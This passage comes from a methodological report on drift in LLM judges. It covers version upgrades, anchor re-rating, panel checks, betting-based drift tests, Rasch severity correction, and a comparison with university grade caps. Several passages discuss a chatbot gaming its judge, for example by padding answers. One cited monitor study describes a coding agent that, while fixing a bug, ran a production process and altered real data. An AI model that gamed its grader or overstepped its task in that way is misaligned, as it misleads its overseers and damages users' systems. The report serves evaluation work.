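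These trials used only the first and third questions. On the GPT anchors, τ was 0.85 between the two versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated rankings by the same version. Taken literally, the second question would have meant rescoring or keeping the old judge, both here and for all three open-weight pairs. A rule that stops every upgrade is not much help in choosing between remedies, and a shortfall of 0.04 on 48 anchors may be chance. The second question probably needs a margin, such as the smallest shortfall the company would care about.

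Zhang and Yang acknowledge that they set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and that five pairs of judges are enough to disprove a general rule but not to show how judges usually change. They could not freeze the commercial models, which providers may alter without notice. No one has yet tested the procedure in a real replacement that the researchers did not choose, such as a move to another company's model. Such moves may be more disruptive, since swapping one family for another among their own judges shifted the average by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

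The results also depend on the task. When the same open-weight judges reviewed 48 pieces of code, Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared. Mistral's new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one but still distinguished correct code from faulty code, and no single score accounted for more than 31% of items. A company that uses one judge for both customer service and programming answers therefore needs separate anchors for each.

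### Five upgrades in essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli that found judges up to 219 points apart, also compared older and newer models. It too was preregistered, and it made 110,571 calls to 12 judges. For the version comparison, each judge scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit measures agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

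| Upgrade | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have dropped by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, with no change in the students' writing.

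Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with humans stays the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five upgrades. Most judges were harsher than the human scorers, so more lenient versions tended to move closer to the human scores and stricter ones further away. Ordinary correlation, which ignores severity, even rose slightly between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, from 0.51 to 0.53.

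Two other predictions also failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed most with humans. Some neighbouring judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects. The second prediction was that repeated scoring would make judges as accurate as a second trained human. The best judge reached that accuracy on only one of four sets of English essays.

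Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts caused by upgrades at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus would take about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline almost completely on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

Individual decisions were harder to correct, as they were for the research proposals. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though the human scores would have passed them. Calibration reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

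The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services, with no record of who marked each essay, so they are an imperfect standard. This matters less when comparing versions, because the comparisons use the same essays. Amazon hosted all the models, and a change in its software could explain part of any shift.

### Are newer judges kinder or harsher?

In these two studies, newer versions of a judge were not consistently more lenient or stricter than the versions they replaced. Of the ten upgrades, five made the judge more lenient, four made it stricter, and the direction of Gemma's change was unclear. Ten upgrades are too few to rule out a mild tendency, but they do rule out one that a company could rely on. The direction can differ even within a single model line, as it did in two successive upgrades of Claude Sonnet.

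The same upgrade can also make a judge stricter on one task and more lenient on another. Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than Sonnet 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones, by about 3% of the score range on average. The English results depended more on the wording of the prompt, so this small difference may not be stable.

Zhang and Yang suggest that whether scores rise or fall depends on the old judge's mistakes. The old Qwen had scored clean proposals too low, so its successor gave them higher scores when it corrected this. The old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too high, and its successor scored them lower. The explanation is plausible, but a company can't use it to predict the effect of a replacement unless it has reliable labels that show where its current judge is wrong.

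Upgrading a monitor for AI agents can also change its ratings. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the harm in records of coding agents' work on a scale from 1 to 10. In one record, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed real data. The reference rating was 8. Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2 and Sonnet 5 a 5, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both gave it a 7. Gemini's rating fell from 7 with 2.5 Pro to 6 with 3.1 Pro. If a rating of 5 or more triggered human review, the Sonnet upgrade would have added this case to the queue, though one record isn't enough to judge a model's average severity.

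Newer judges are not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how often judges in two series chose the same answer as humans or an answer key. One series consisted of Qwen3 models of increasing size, the other of successive MiniMax releases. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a significant change. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, where moving to the larger one raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases showed a significant change, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

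The judges in these tests mostly chose between two answers, so the tests did not measure leniency. But Yang and colleagues found that padding an answer swayed the MiniMax judges much less than the smallest Qwen3 judge. Padded answers may therefore lose points under a new judge because the old one overrated them, as can also happen with a retrained reward model.

### Keeping old and new scores apart

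When scores from a new version can't be compared directly with old ones, some developers rescore the old results, and others keep the old scores and label them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores on the medical test HealthBench from an updated version of the test software, and OpenAI recalculated its earlier models' scores to match. The multilingual benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) uses a single panel of judges for each version of its leaderboard and treats scores as comparable only within a version.

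*ROSE* (2026), a method for checking database queries written by AI, attaches the judge's name and release month to every score. A new judge replaces the old one only if it agrees better with expert labels on all four of the method's agreement measures. This rule guards against worse judges, but a new judge that passes could still be more lenient, so each score still needs the judge's name and release month.

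Rescoring requires the old answers, and comparing judges requires the old judge or its saved scores. These may not be available. During the essay audit, Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 when its provider restricted it as outdated. A company should therefore have its current judge score the anchors well before it expects to replace that judge.

Rescoring can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines changes in evaluation software, which can change scores just as a new judge can. One announced and documented update reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings on a leaderboard of 17 systems. In another case, a faulty check in the software lowered the results of four old files by 59 to 82 points when they were rescored, and the software printed the new scores without an error message.

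## Finding out what moved: anchors, fresh labels and drift tests

When the chatbot company's share of 5s rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, the chatbot may have improved, the judge may have lowered its boundary for a 5, or the chatbot may have learned to game the judge. Two further measurements can usually distinguish these causes. For these, the company must save a random sample of the original chatbot's answers before the rise, to serve as anchors, along with a trusted panel's ratings of them.

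### Two checks

For one check, the current judge rates the anchors again. For the other, a panel that still applies the original standard rates a random sample of the chatbot's current answers. In every row of the table, the judge gives 30.9% of the current answers a score of 5.

| What happened | Anchors the judge now rates 5 | Current answers the panel rates excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot improved by 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
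| Top boundary fell by 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| Gaming added 0.5 to perceived quality | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot improved by 0.3 and boundary fell by 0.2 | 21.2% | 24.2% |

Re-rating the anchors shows whether the grader has changed, but not whether the chatbot is gaming it. The chatbot wrote the anchors before it learned to exploit the judge, and later training doesn't change them, so a frozen judge rates them as it always did, even while it gives undeserved 5s to new answers. A company that only re-rated its anchors would get 15.9% whether the chatbot had really improved or was gaming the judge, and could easily mistake gaming for progress.

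When a rise has more than one cause, a little arithmetic can separate them. On a bell curve with a constant spread, the rise from 15.9% to 30.9% means the judge's ratings have gone up by 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose the judge now gives 21.2% of the anchors a 5, which means its boundary has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations, and the panel rates 18.4% of current answers excellent, which means quality has risen by 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is unexplained.

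Gaming is the most obvious explanation for the remainder, but a judge can also overrate honest answers of a kind that used to be rare. The company should read the answers that the judge rates 5 and the panel does not, and look for shared features. If most are padded, for example, it can check whether padding became more common during training.

The checks are worth running even when the share of 5s has not changed. If the chatbot improved by 0.5 and the boundary rose by the same amount, the share would stay at 15.9%. But the judge would give a 5 to only 6.7% of the anchors, and the panel would rate 30.9% of the current answers excellent.

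### Keeping the panel's standard in place

The panel's standard can drift too, for instance because bad answers have become rare. The company should give the panel a random mix of old and current answers, including the anchors, and hide the dates, the model versions and the judge's ratings. Raters may still recognise the chatbot's newer style, but they can't simply assume a recent answer is better.

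Rating the old answers again also lets researchers correct for a change in the panel's standard. Suppose the panel has become stricter by 0.2 standard deviations since it first rated the anchors, and the chatbot has improved by 0.5. The panel now rates 11.5% of the old answers and 24.2% of the current ones excellent, so the boundary is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean of the old answers and 0.7 above the mean of the current ones. The difference is still 0.5, the chatbot's improvement, because the stricter standard affected both groups equally.

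Testing organisations have long done something similar. In a practice called trend scoring, the American school assessment NAEP has current scorers re-mark answers from earlier years to show statistically that scoring is comparable across years. In clinical exams, *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* compared the scores that examiners gave to the same recorded performances early and late in a sequence. The late scores were 1.3 points, or 6.2%, lower, a difference that must have come from a change in the examiners.

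Trained scorers can also stay fairly steady. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay scorers who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in this result, but the study appeared in an academic journal.

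Choosing anchors by their old ratings can make a judge appear to drift when it hasn't. Suppose the company picks mostly answers that the judge once rated 5. Some got that rating through random error, so they drop to 4 when the judge rates them again, and the judge seems to have become stricter.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example with scores of 1 and 2. On rescoring, half of the responses get a 1 and half get a 2, whatever their old score. With equal numbers of old 1s and 2s, the average stays the same. With ten old 1s and ninety old 2s, it falls by 0.4. With eighty old 1s and twenty old 2s, it rises by 0.3. The rescorers behave the same way in all three cases. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already studied how the choice of responses affects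 such comparisons.

The remedy is to compare the new ratings with a second set made at the original time. If, for example, 80% of the answers first rated 5 got a 5 again in that second set, and 80% also get a 5 now, the standard has not moved. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, only this kind of comparison was effective. A random sample of old answers avoids the problem, because nobody selected them by their ratings.

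### How many answers each check needs

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15.9% to 30.9% and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the panel rates separate random samples of old and current answers, each sample needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the chosen false-alarm risk with the chosen chance of detection. Here n is 7.85 × 0.347/0.0225, or about 120, so the panel has to rate about 240 answers.

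The anchor check needs fewer answers because the judge rates the same ones before and after. If the boundary falls by 0.5 and the judge makes no random errors, 15% of the anchors move up to a 5 and none move down. If moves in either direction were equally likely, six moves would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. With about 50 anchors, the company has an 80% chance of seeing at least six moves. If the judge were erratic and moved 20% of the anchors up and 5% down, the company would need about 85 anchors.

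Smaller shifts take far more data to detect. A change of 0.1 raises the share only from 15.9% to 18.4%. Detecting it would take about 310 anchors with a steady judge, but the panel would need about 3,450 answers from each period. A company can therefore monitor its judge closely with a few hundred anchors, but it will probably miss small amounts of gaming.

The panel can save effort by rating only answers that the judge rated 5. Suppose the panel confirmed 90% of these at the start and confirms about half now. About 20 answers from each period would usually be enough to detect such a large fall. The fall shows that answers the judge rates 5 are now less likely to be excellent, and the anchors can show whether the judge's boundary moved. But the panel would learn nothing about excellent answers that the judge had rated 4.

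Detailed scores also carry more information than a category, which is why the essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* could detect most version changes with only 20 essays, which the judges scored from 0 to 1,000. Monitoring each judge's agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the largest shift 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

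### Why repeated looking causes false alarms

These numbers assume the company tests once, at a time fixed in advance. Many companies instead watch a dashboard and react when something looks wrong. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent looks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Successive looks usually share most of their data, so the risk still rises with each look, but more slowly.

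Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, raises false alarms on anchor ratings. The test was rerun on the most recent ratings each time a new one arrived. When the judge never changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. About 27 independent tests at the 5% level would also have a 75% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

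A company that tests once a month can divide its allowed false-alarm risk among the tests. Twelve tests a year, each with a false-alarm risk of 0.4%, have a combined risk of at most 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive, and it doesn't work for a company that wants to check for drift after every rating.

### A bet against the judge

Li uses a test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results. It starts with a fixed set of up to 200 answers, called anchors, that people have rated on several criteria. While the system runs, the current judge rates a randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary answers. The anchors and their human ratings don't change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones must come from the judge.

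With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2.

It is 0.5 when the two agree and smaller when the judge is stricter. Let m be the average gap that the original judge had over the whole anchor set. The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each anchor rating, choose a stake λ using only earlier ratings.
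3. After the rating, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(m − g).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a fixed threshold.

If the judge has not changed, g equals m on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever multiplies its starting wealth by 100 is at most 1%, however long it runs, and checking it constantly does not raise that limit. A second bet with g − m in place of m − g checks whether the judge has become more lenient.

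Five criteria and two directions make ten bets. Li allows a total false-alarm risk of 10%, which leaves 1% for each bet and sets the threshold at 100. Suppose m is 0.5 and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 below the human rating. Then g is 0.4, and with a stake of 1 the wealth grows by 10% at each rating, passing 100 after 49 ratings. If every fifth answer triggers an anchor rating, this takes about 245 answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth, but a larger stake can speed it up.

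### System or judge?

A separate betting test watches the judge's scores for current answers and raises an alarm if they fall. The rule for combining the two tests uses a waiting period, W:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or no more than W answers after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so within W answers, the verdict is "system".

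The verdict is also "judge" when the judge and the system have both changed. Li chose this because a changed judge can't be trusted to confirm a problem with the system. The company should recalibrate the judge, then check the system again.

In the main experiment on a version change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge partway through streams of 1,200 answers. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and an anchor rating after every fifth answer, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, typically after about 500 answers. The paper elsewhere gives the detection rate as 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On summaries, the test detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, rated a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each kind of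 text.

The rule never attributed the change to the system in these runs, but its main test responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. A stricter judge is therefore a better test of the rule. Li gave the original judge harsher instructions, which lowered most of its scores for chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15. The rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a W of 300, but in only 91 with a W of 50. On summaries, where the harsher instructions had a larger effect, it was correct in all 120 runs with a W of 300.

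Too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In another experiment, the judge's scores fell by 0.25. With 50 anchors rated infrequently and a W of 50, the main test usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test, and the rule wrongly blamed the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. A company might then withdraw a chatbot that had not become worse.

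The recommended set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge rate every answer, and the anchors account for 20 of those 64 percentage points. It missed 17 of 60 real declines in the quality of chatbot answers. It would also miss a model gaming the strong judge, so a company that trains against its judge still needs the panel.

### Adjusting for severity

Once the company knows that its graders differ in severity, it can adjust their ratings with the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the threshold model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. For the chatbot company, it would be

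ln(P(rating k)/P(rating k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, that an answer gets the higher of two neighbouring ratings. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, α is how severe the grader is, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from rating k − 1 to rating k.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and τ₅ is 1. For a grader with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.5, so if the score is either a 4 or a 5, the chance of a 5 is 62%. For a grader with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The answer would need a quality of 2.5 to have a 62% chance with the stricter grader. The model subtracts this difference in severity before it compares answers.

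The estimates need some answers that several graders have rated, and the anchors provide them. If one judge rated only January's answers and another only February's, no calculation could separate the judges' severity from the chatbot's progress. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the scores of comments and the difficulty of the questions at values from human ratings, then estimated only the language models' severity and thresholds. The company could do the same with its anchors to put each new judge on the original human scale.

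Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, use a related model for a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Five judges scored 53 combinations of model and thinking level. The most lenient and strictest judges differed by 1.10 logits, or a factor of about three in the odds, so the most lenient would typically give 0.75 to a response that the strictest scored 0.50. The judges' average scores differed by at most 8.2 percentage points, presumably because many scores were close to 0 or 1, where a shift in logits changes the score little.

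When a single judge's scores were not corrected for severity, the models' estimated abilities were off by 0.15 to 0.36 logits on average, depending on the judge. The models span about 3 logits. With the correction, the average error was 0.10 to 0.16 logits, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking. But the correction works only for these five judges because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a new judge must score the problems before anyone can estimate its severity.

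Using a single severity number also assumes that a judge is equally strict at every level of quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, judges scored the weakest fifth of Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, because the essays with the highest scores include some that people overrated. A check that avoided this problem found the same pattern in two of four sets of English essays, no pattern in another and the opposite pattern in the last. The company should therefore compare severity on weak and strong anchors before it relies on one number.

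More anchors can't remove a judge's disagreements with people about individual answers. In the same audit, subtracting each judge's average severity, measured on ten human-scored essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167. With 100 essays, the error was still 160. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) adjusted for severity and found that the news summaries that still got unexpected ratings from people were mostly different from those that got them from language models. The models had particular trouble rating consistency with the source, while people found coherence harder to rate. Human review is therefore still useful for some answers even after a careful correction for severity.

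A rater's severity may also change during a project. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* gives each rater a separate severity for each period. The researchers tried it on student essays and told some of the raters to become steadily stricter or more lenient. A company could use such a model for a human panel that works for several months.

### When to recalibrate a judge

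A frozen judge can agree less with people over time because its cases have changed. Anchors won't reveal this, since they stay the same. The company has to compare the judge with people on current answers and decide how much disagreement should trigger a recalibration.

Kleinkop and colleagues used their streams of 500 chatbot turns to compare two policies for when to rewrite the judge's prompt. One rewrote it on a fixed schedule, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and the other whenever the judge's average error over the most recent turns reached a limit. The table shows the average error, in points on the five-point scale, for two ways of improving the prompt. In these streams, low human ratings were common before turn 214 and high ones after it.

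| When the prompt changes | Evolving the whole prompt | Rewriting only the scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of 0.6 over 20 turns | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Recalibrating in response to errors did at least as well as recalibrating on a fixed schedule in seven of eight cases, and the most sensitive trigger did best. But that trigger's threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's usual error, so it must have fired often. Its advantage may come from more frequent recalibration rather than better timing. The comparison used only three streams and one judge model.

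Recalibration did not fully undo the damage from the change in cases. In a larger set of runs on the fixed schedule, every method lost some of its advantage over the original prompt right after the change. By the end, all of them clearly beat the original prompt again, but most did so by less than before the change. A prompt tuned closely to recent cases may do worse when the cases change, so the company should include some older answers when it tunes.

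In these experiments, a human rating was available immediately after every turn. If the chatbot company's panel rates 20 answers a week, the shortest window takes a week to fill, and by then the judge may have rated 10,000 answers. Chance variation in a short window will also trigger some unnecessary recalibrations.

Changing the judge's prompt makes it a different grader, so the company should have the old and new versions rate the anchors before it compares their scores, as it would when upgrading to a newer model. Before tuning the judge to the panel, the company should check whether the panel's standard has drifted, because tuning would build that drift into the judge.

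### How anchors fail

An anchor set can miss a change if too few of its answers are close to the boundary. When the top boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, only answers with a quality between those values move up to a 5. A random set of 200 contains about 30 of them. If the company chose only clear examples, with qualities below 0 or above 1.5, a judge without random errors would give the same number of 5s before and after the change. The company can add borderline answers on purpose, but then the share of 5s among the anchors will no longer start at 15.9%, so the company needs a new baseline. It also needs separate borderline answers for the human review boundary.

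Anchors can also leak into training. If the company trains its reward model on them, or puts them in the judge's prompt as examples, the grader may learn their correct ratings while its standard for other answers shifts. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if the company uses the same anchors to set a cut-off and then to check it. The anchors will show no change because the company adjusted the cut-off to fit them.

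Keeping some test items private makes leakage easier to detect. The GIM benchmark has 615 public problems and 205 private ones, and Patel and colleagues compare each model's ability on both sets. A model that had learned the public answers would do better on the public set. They found no such pattern and plan to review any model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. The chatbot company could use half of its anchors for calibration and keep the other half only for checking. If the judge's boundary seems stable on the first half but has moved on the second, the first half has probably leaked.

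Even a well-kept set of anchors becomes outdated. An answer about tax rules that was excellent last year may be wrong now, and the company may decide that "excellent" should require something new, such as citing sources. The judge's ratings of the anchors would then have good reason to move away from the old human labels. England's National Reference Test dropped two questions for related reasons. Old anchors may also contain few examples of what users now ask for. Li warns that a test on all anchors together is less sensitive to a change confined to one topic.

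The company should therefore replace part of the set at a time. Before it retires any anchors, the current judge and the panel should rate the old and new ones together, so that the new ones start on the old scale. Replacing the whole set at once and calculating a new baseline would hide any drift up to that point.

Each replacement adds a small error. If each one shifts the standard by a random, independent error of about 0.05 standard deviations, nine replacements will typically shift it by 0.15, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of replacements. The company can check the total error directly if it keeps a few dozen durable answers from the original set.

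## Choosing between fixed standards, quotas and comparisons

Anchors and fresh labels can keep a boundary in place, but the chatbot company also has to decide what to hold fixed. It could define an excellent answer by a fixed standard, such as a quality above 1. It could set a quota and count the best 15.9% of each month's answers as excellent. Or it could compare answers with each other, for example by counting how often the new chatbot's answer beats the old one's.

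Suppose the chatbot's average quality rises by 0.5. Under the fixed standard, the share of excellent answers rises from 15.9% to 30.9%. Under the quota, the share stays at 15.9%, and the quality an answer needs to be rated excellent rises from 1 to 1.5. In the direct comparison, the new chatbot beats the old one about 64% of the time, if the qualities of the two answers vary independently.

If the judge instead becomes more lenient by 0.5, the share of answers above the fixed standard rises just as much. The quota and the comparison give the same results as before, because every answer's score rises equally.

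| Definition | What stays constant | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | The quality an answer needs, if the grader doesn't drift | Control over how many answers reach the top |
| Quota | The share of answers at the top | Any sign of whether quality has changed |
| Comparison | The other answers, if the company keeps the same ones | Any measure of whether the winner is good |

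A company that always compares the chatbot with last month's version would see a win rate of 64% every month if quality kept rising by 0.5 a month. Comparing it with the original version would show total progress, but only for a while, since the win rate would reach 98% after six months. None of the three definitions prevents gaming. If the judge overrates padding, a padded answer can pass a fixed standard, rank high enough to fall within the quota and win a comparison.

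Universities often mix these definitions in a single grade. When Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences proposed limiting the number of A's, it wrote that "mastery is an absolute measure whereas distinction is a relative measure" (Harvard FAS, 2026). Several American universities have tried such limits, and their experience shows how people respond when a category has a fixed size.

### Princeton's 35% target

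A grades at Princeton rose from 30% to 48% of all grades between 1974 and 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*. In 2004 the faculty set a target that each department should, over time, give A-range grades (A+, A or A−) for no more than 35% of course work and 55% of independent work, according to Princeton University's *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment* (2013). The A-range share in courses was 39.3% in 2005. In 2008–11 it was 40.1%, still above the target, according to Ollwerther's *A pause in progress toward meeting grade-deflation goal*.

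The target may not have caused all of the fall in grades. According to Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014), a committee that reviewed the target found that grades had begun to decline a year before it took effect, largely because the faculty had become more aware of the problem. The share of A's at Harvard likewise fell by nearly seven percentage points in autumn 2025, before any cap existed, so attention alone can evidently lower grades for a time.

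Princeton dropped the target in 2014. The committee had found no measurable harm to students' chances of getting jobs or graduate places, but students often mistook the target for a quota in each course and felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. The committee's chair, Clarence Rowley, says in WHYY's *Princeton nixes suggested limit on ‘A’ grades* that some students "were intentionally not helping each other".

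Each department then set its own standards. The physicist Daniel Marlow warned that without a number "it will be hard to avoid an upward drift", Princeton Alumni Weekly reported. By 2024–25, 66.7% of course grades were in the A range, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. In *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026), Rowley says the committee may have been "overly optimistic", and the economist Smita Brunnermeier attributes higher grades in her department to better exams and theses, since students have more resources than a decade ago. Princeton has no repeated exam that would show whether students' work has improved. Grades also rose steeply at Harvard over that decade, so the repeal probably allowed the rise rather than causing it.

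Princeton's A+ shows how a fixed standard can turn into a comparison. Princeton reserves the grade for "work of extraordinary merit", but so many students now get an A that some instructors give the A+ to a set percentage of each class, just to tell the best students apart.

### Wellesley's limit on averages

Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, limited average grades instead of the number of A's. From autumn 2004, it capped the average at 3.33, a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Professors with an unusually strong class could write a letter to explain a higher average.

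Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, studied the limit by comparing the departments that had to lower their grades with those that did not. The comparison group was economics and most of the sciences, which already graded below 3.33.

| Outcome in the affected departments | Change relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | Down 0.17 points |
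| Straight A's (29% of grades before) | Down 14 percentage points |
| Grades of B−, B or B+ | Up 17 percentage points |
| Grades of C− or below | No clear change |
| Enrolment in the courses covered | Down by just under a fifth |
| Students majoring in the subject | Down by more than a quarter |
| Students' rating of the professor (1 to 4) | Down 0.11 |

Professors could have kept their A's by giving a few students very low grades, but there is no sign that they did. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the limit did not cover, stayed about the same, so the departments probably hadn't become less popular for some other reason. But the losses look larger than they were, because a student who moves from sociology to economics lowers enrolment in the departments under the limit and also raises it in the departments they are compared with.

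Grades did not fall equally for all students. They fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by about 0.3 for students with the lowest scores on a verbal admission test. Butcher and her colleagues think that crowding at the top of the grade scale had hidden existing gaps, but they acknowledge that greater pressure over grades could have widened them. The limit did lower grades, but averages in the affected departments crept slightly above it from spring 2006, so it still needed enforcement.

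### Harvard's cap

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A's in each course at 20% of the undergraduates plus four, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. A class of 10 can have six A's and a class of 150 can have 34. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027. Instructors can give as many A−'s as they like, or avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Harvard will also use percentile ranks instead of grade averages to award honours.

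The committee that proposed the cap tried to learn from earlier attempts. Harvard FAS's *“A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies” Key Points for Deliberation* (2026) argues that recommendations are not enough and that limiting only A's is the least restrictive remedy. Princeton's target, by contrast, was a recommendation to departments and covered the whole A range.

The extra four A's are meant for small courses, where many faculty members think students do their best work. In *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) objected that with these extra A's the cap would barely affect small classes, and proposed a cap of 0.2N + 0.6√N for a class of N students, rounded up. The table assumes that instructors give as many A's as each formula allows.

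| Class size | A's in 2024–25 | 20% plus four | Schwartz's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 77.1% | 70.8% | 51.1% |
| More than 12 | 61.1% | 26.7% | 28.1% |
| All classes | 63.1% | 32.3% | 31.0% |

The square root term allows for chance variation in the number of extraordinary students in a class. If each student independently has a 20% chance of being extraordinary, a class of N has 0.2N such students on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4√N. Schwartz's formula gives four A's to a class of ten, which would have more than four extraordinary students only about 3% of the time. It would have more than six, the number the adopted cap allows, less than 0.1% of the time. Schwartz concedes that students are not independent, since they choose their courses and learn from each other.

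Luck also matters for the chatbot company if it applies a quota to small batches. Suppose 15.9% of answers are truly excellent and the judge picks the best two of every ten. About 18% of batches contain no excellent answers, 20% contain three or more, and only 28% contain exactly two. The company would do better to apply the quota to a whole month's answers at once.

### Strong classes and easier things to count

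Critics object that a cap penalises classes full of strong students. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, gives the examples of Mathematics 55, a famously demanding course, and the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, whose members must pass an audition. It argues that Harvard has confused a common standard with a common distribution.

Defenders reply that everyone in such a class can still get an A−, and that the course can drop letter grades. Schwartz adds that an A in an advanced class should mean work that is extraordinary among advanced students. This is consistent, but the same work could then get an A in one course and an A− in another, and an employer would have to know how strong each class was to interpret the grades. The chatbot company would have the same problem if it set a separate quota for each topic, since an excellent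 programming answer might not qualify while a mediocre cooking answer did.

Instructors may also change what they measure to make students easier to rank. In 2024–25, 150 of the 152 courses in Harvard's theatre, music and visual arts departments would have exceeded the cap on A's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Peter Simpson, who teaches acting, now grades attendance, punctuality and a weekly writing assignment. He doesn't yet know how to grade a student who acts brilliantly but does poorly on these. If attendance decides who gets an A, the share of A's can stay within the cap while the grade becomes a worse measure of acting.

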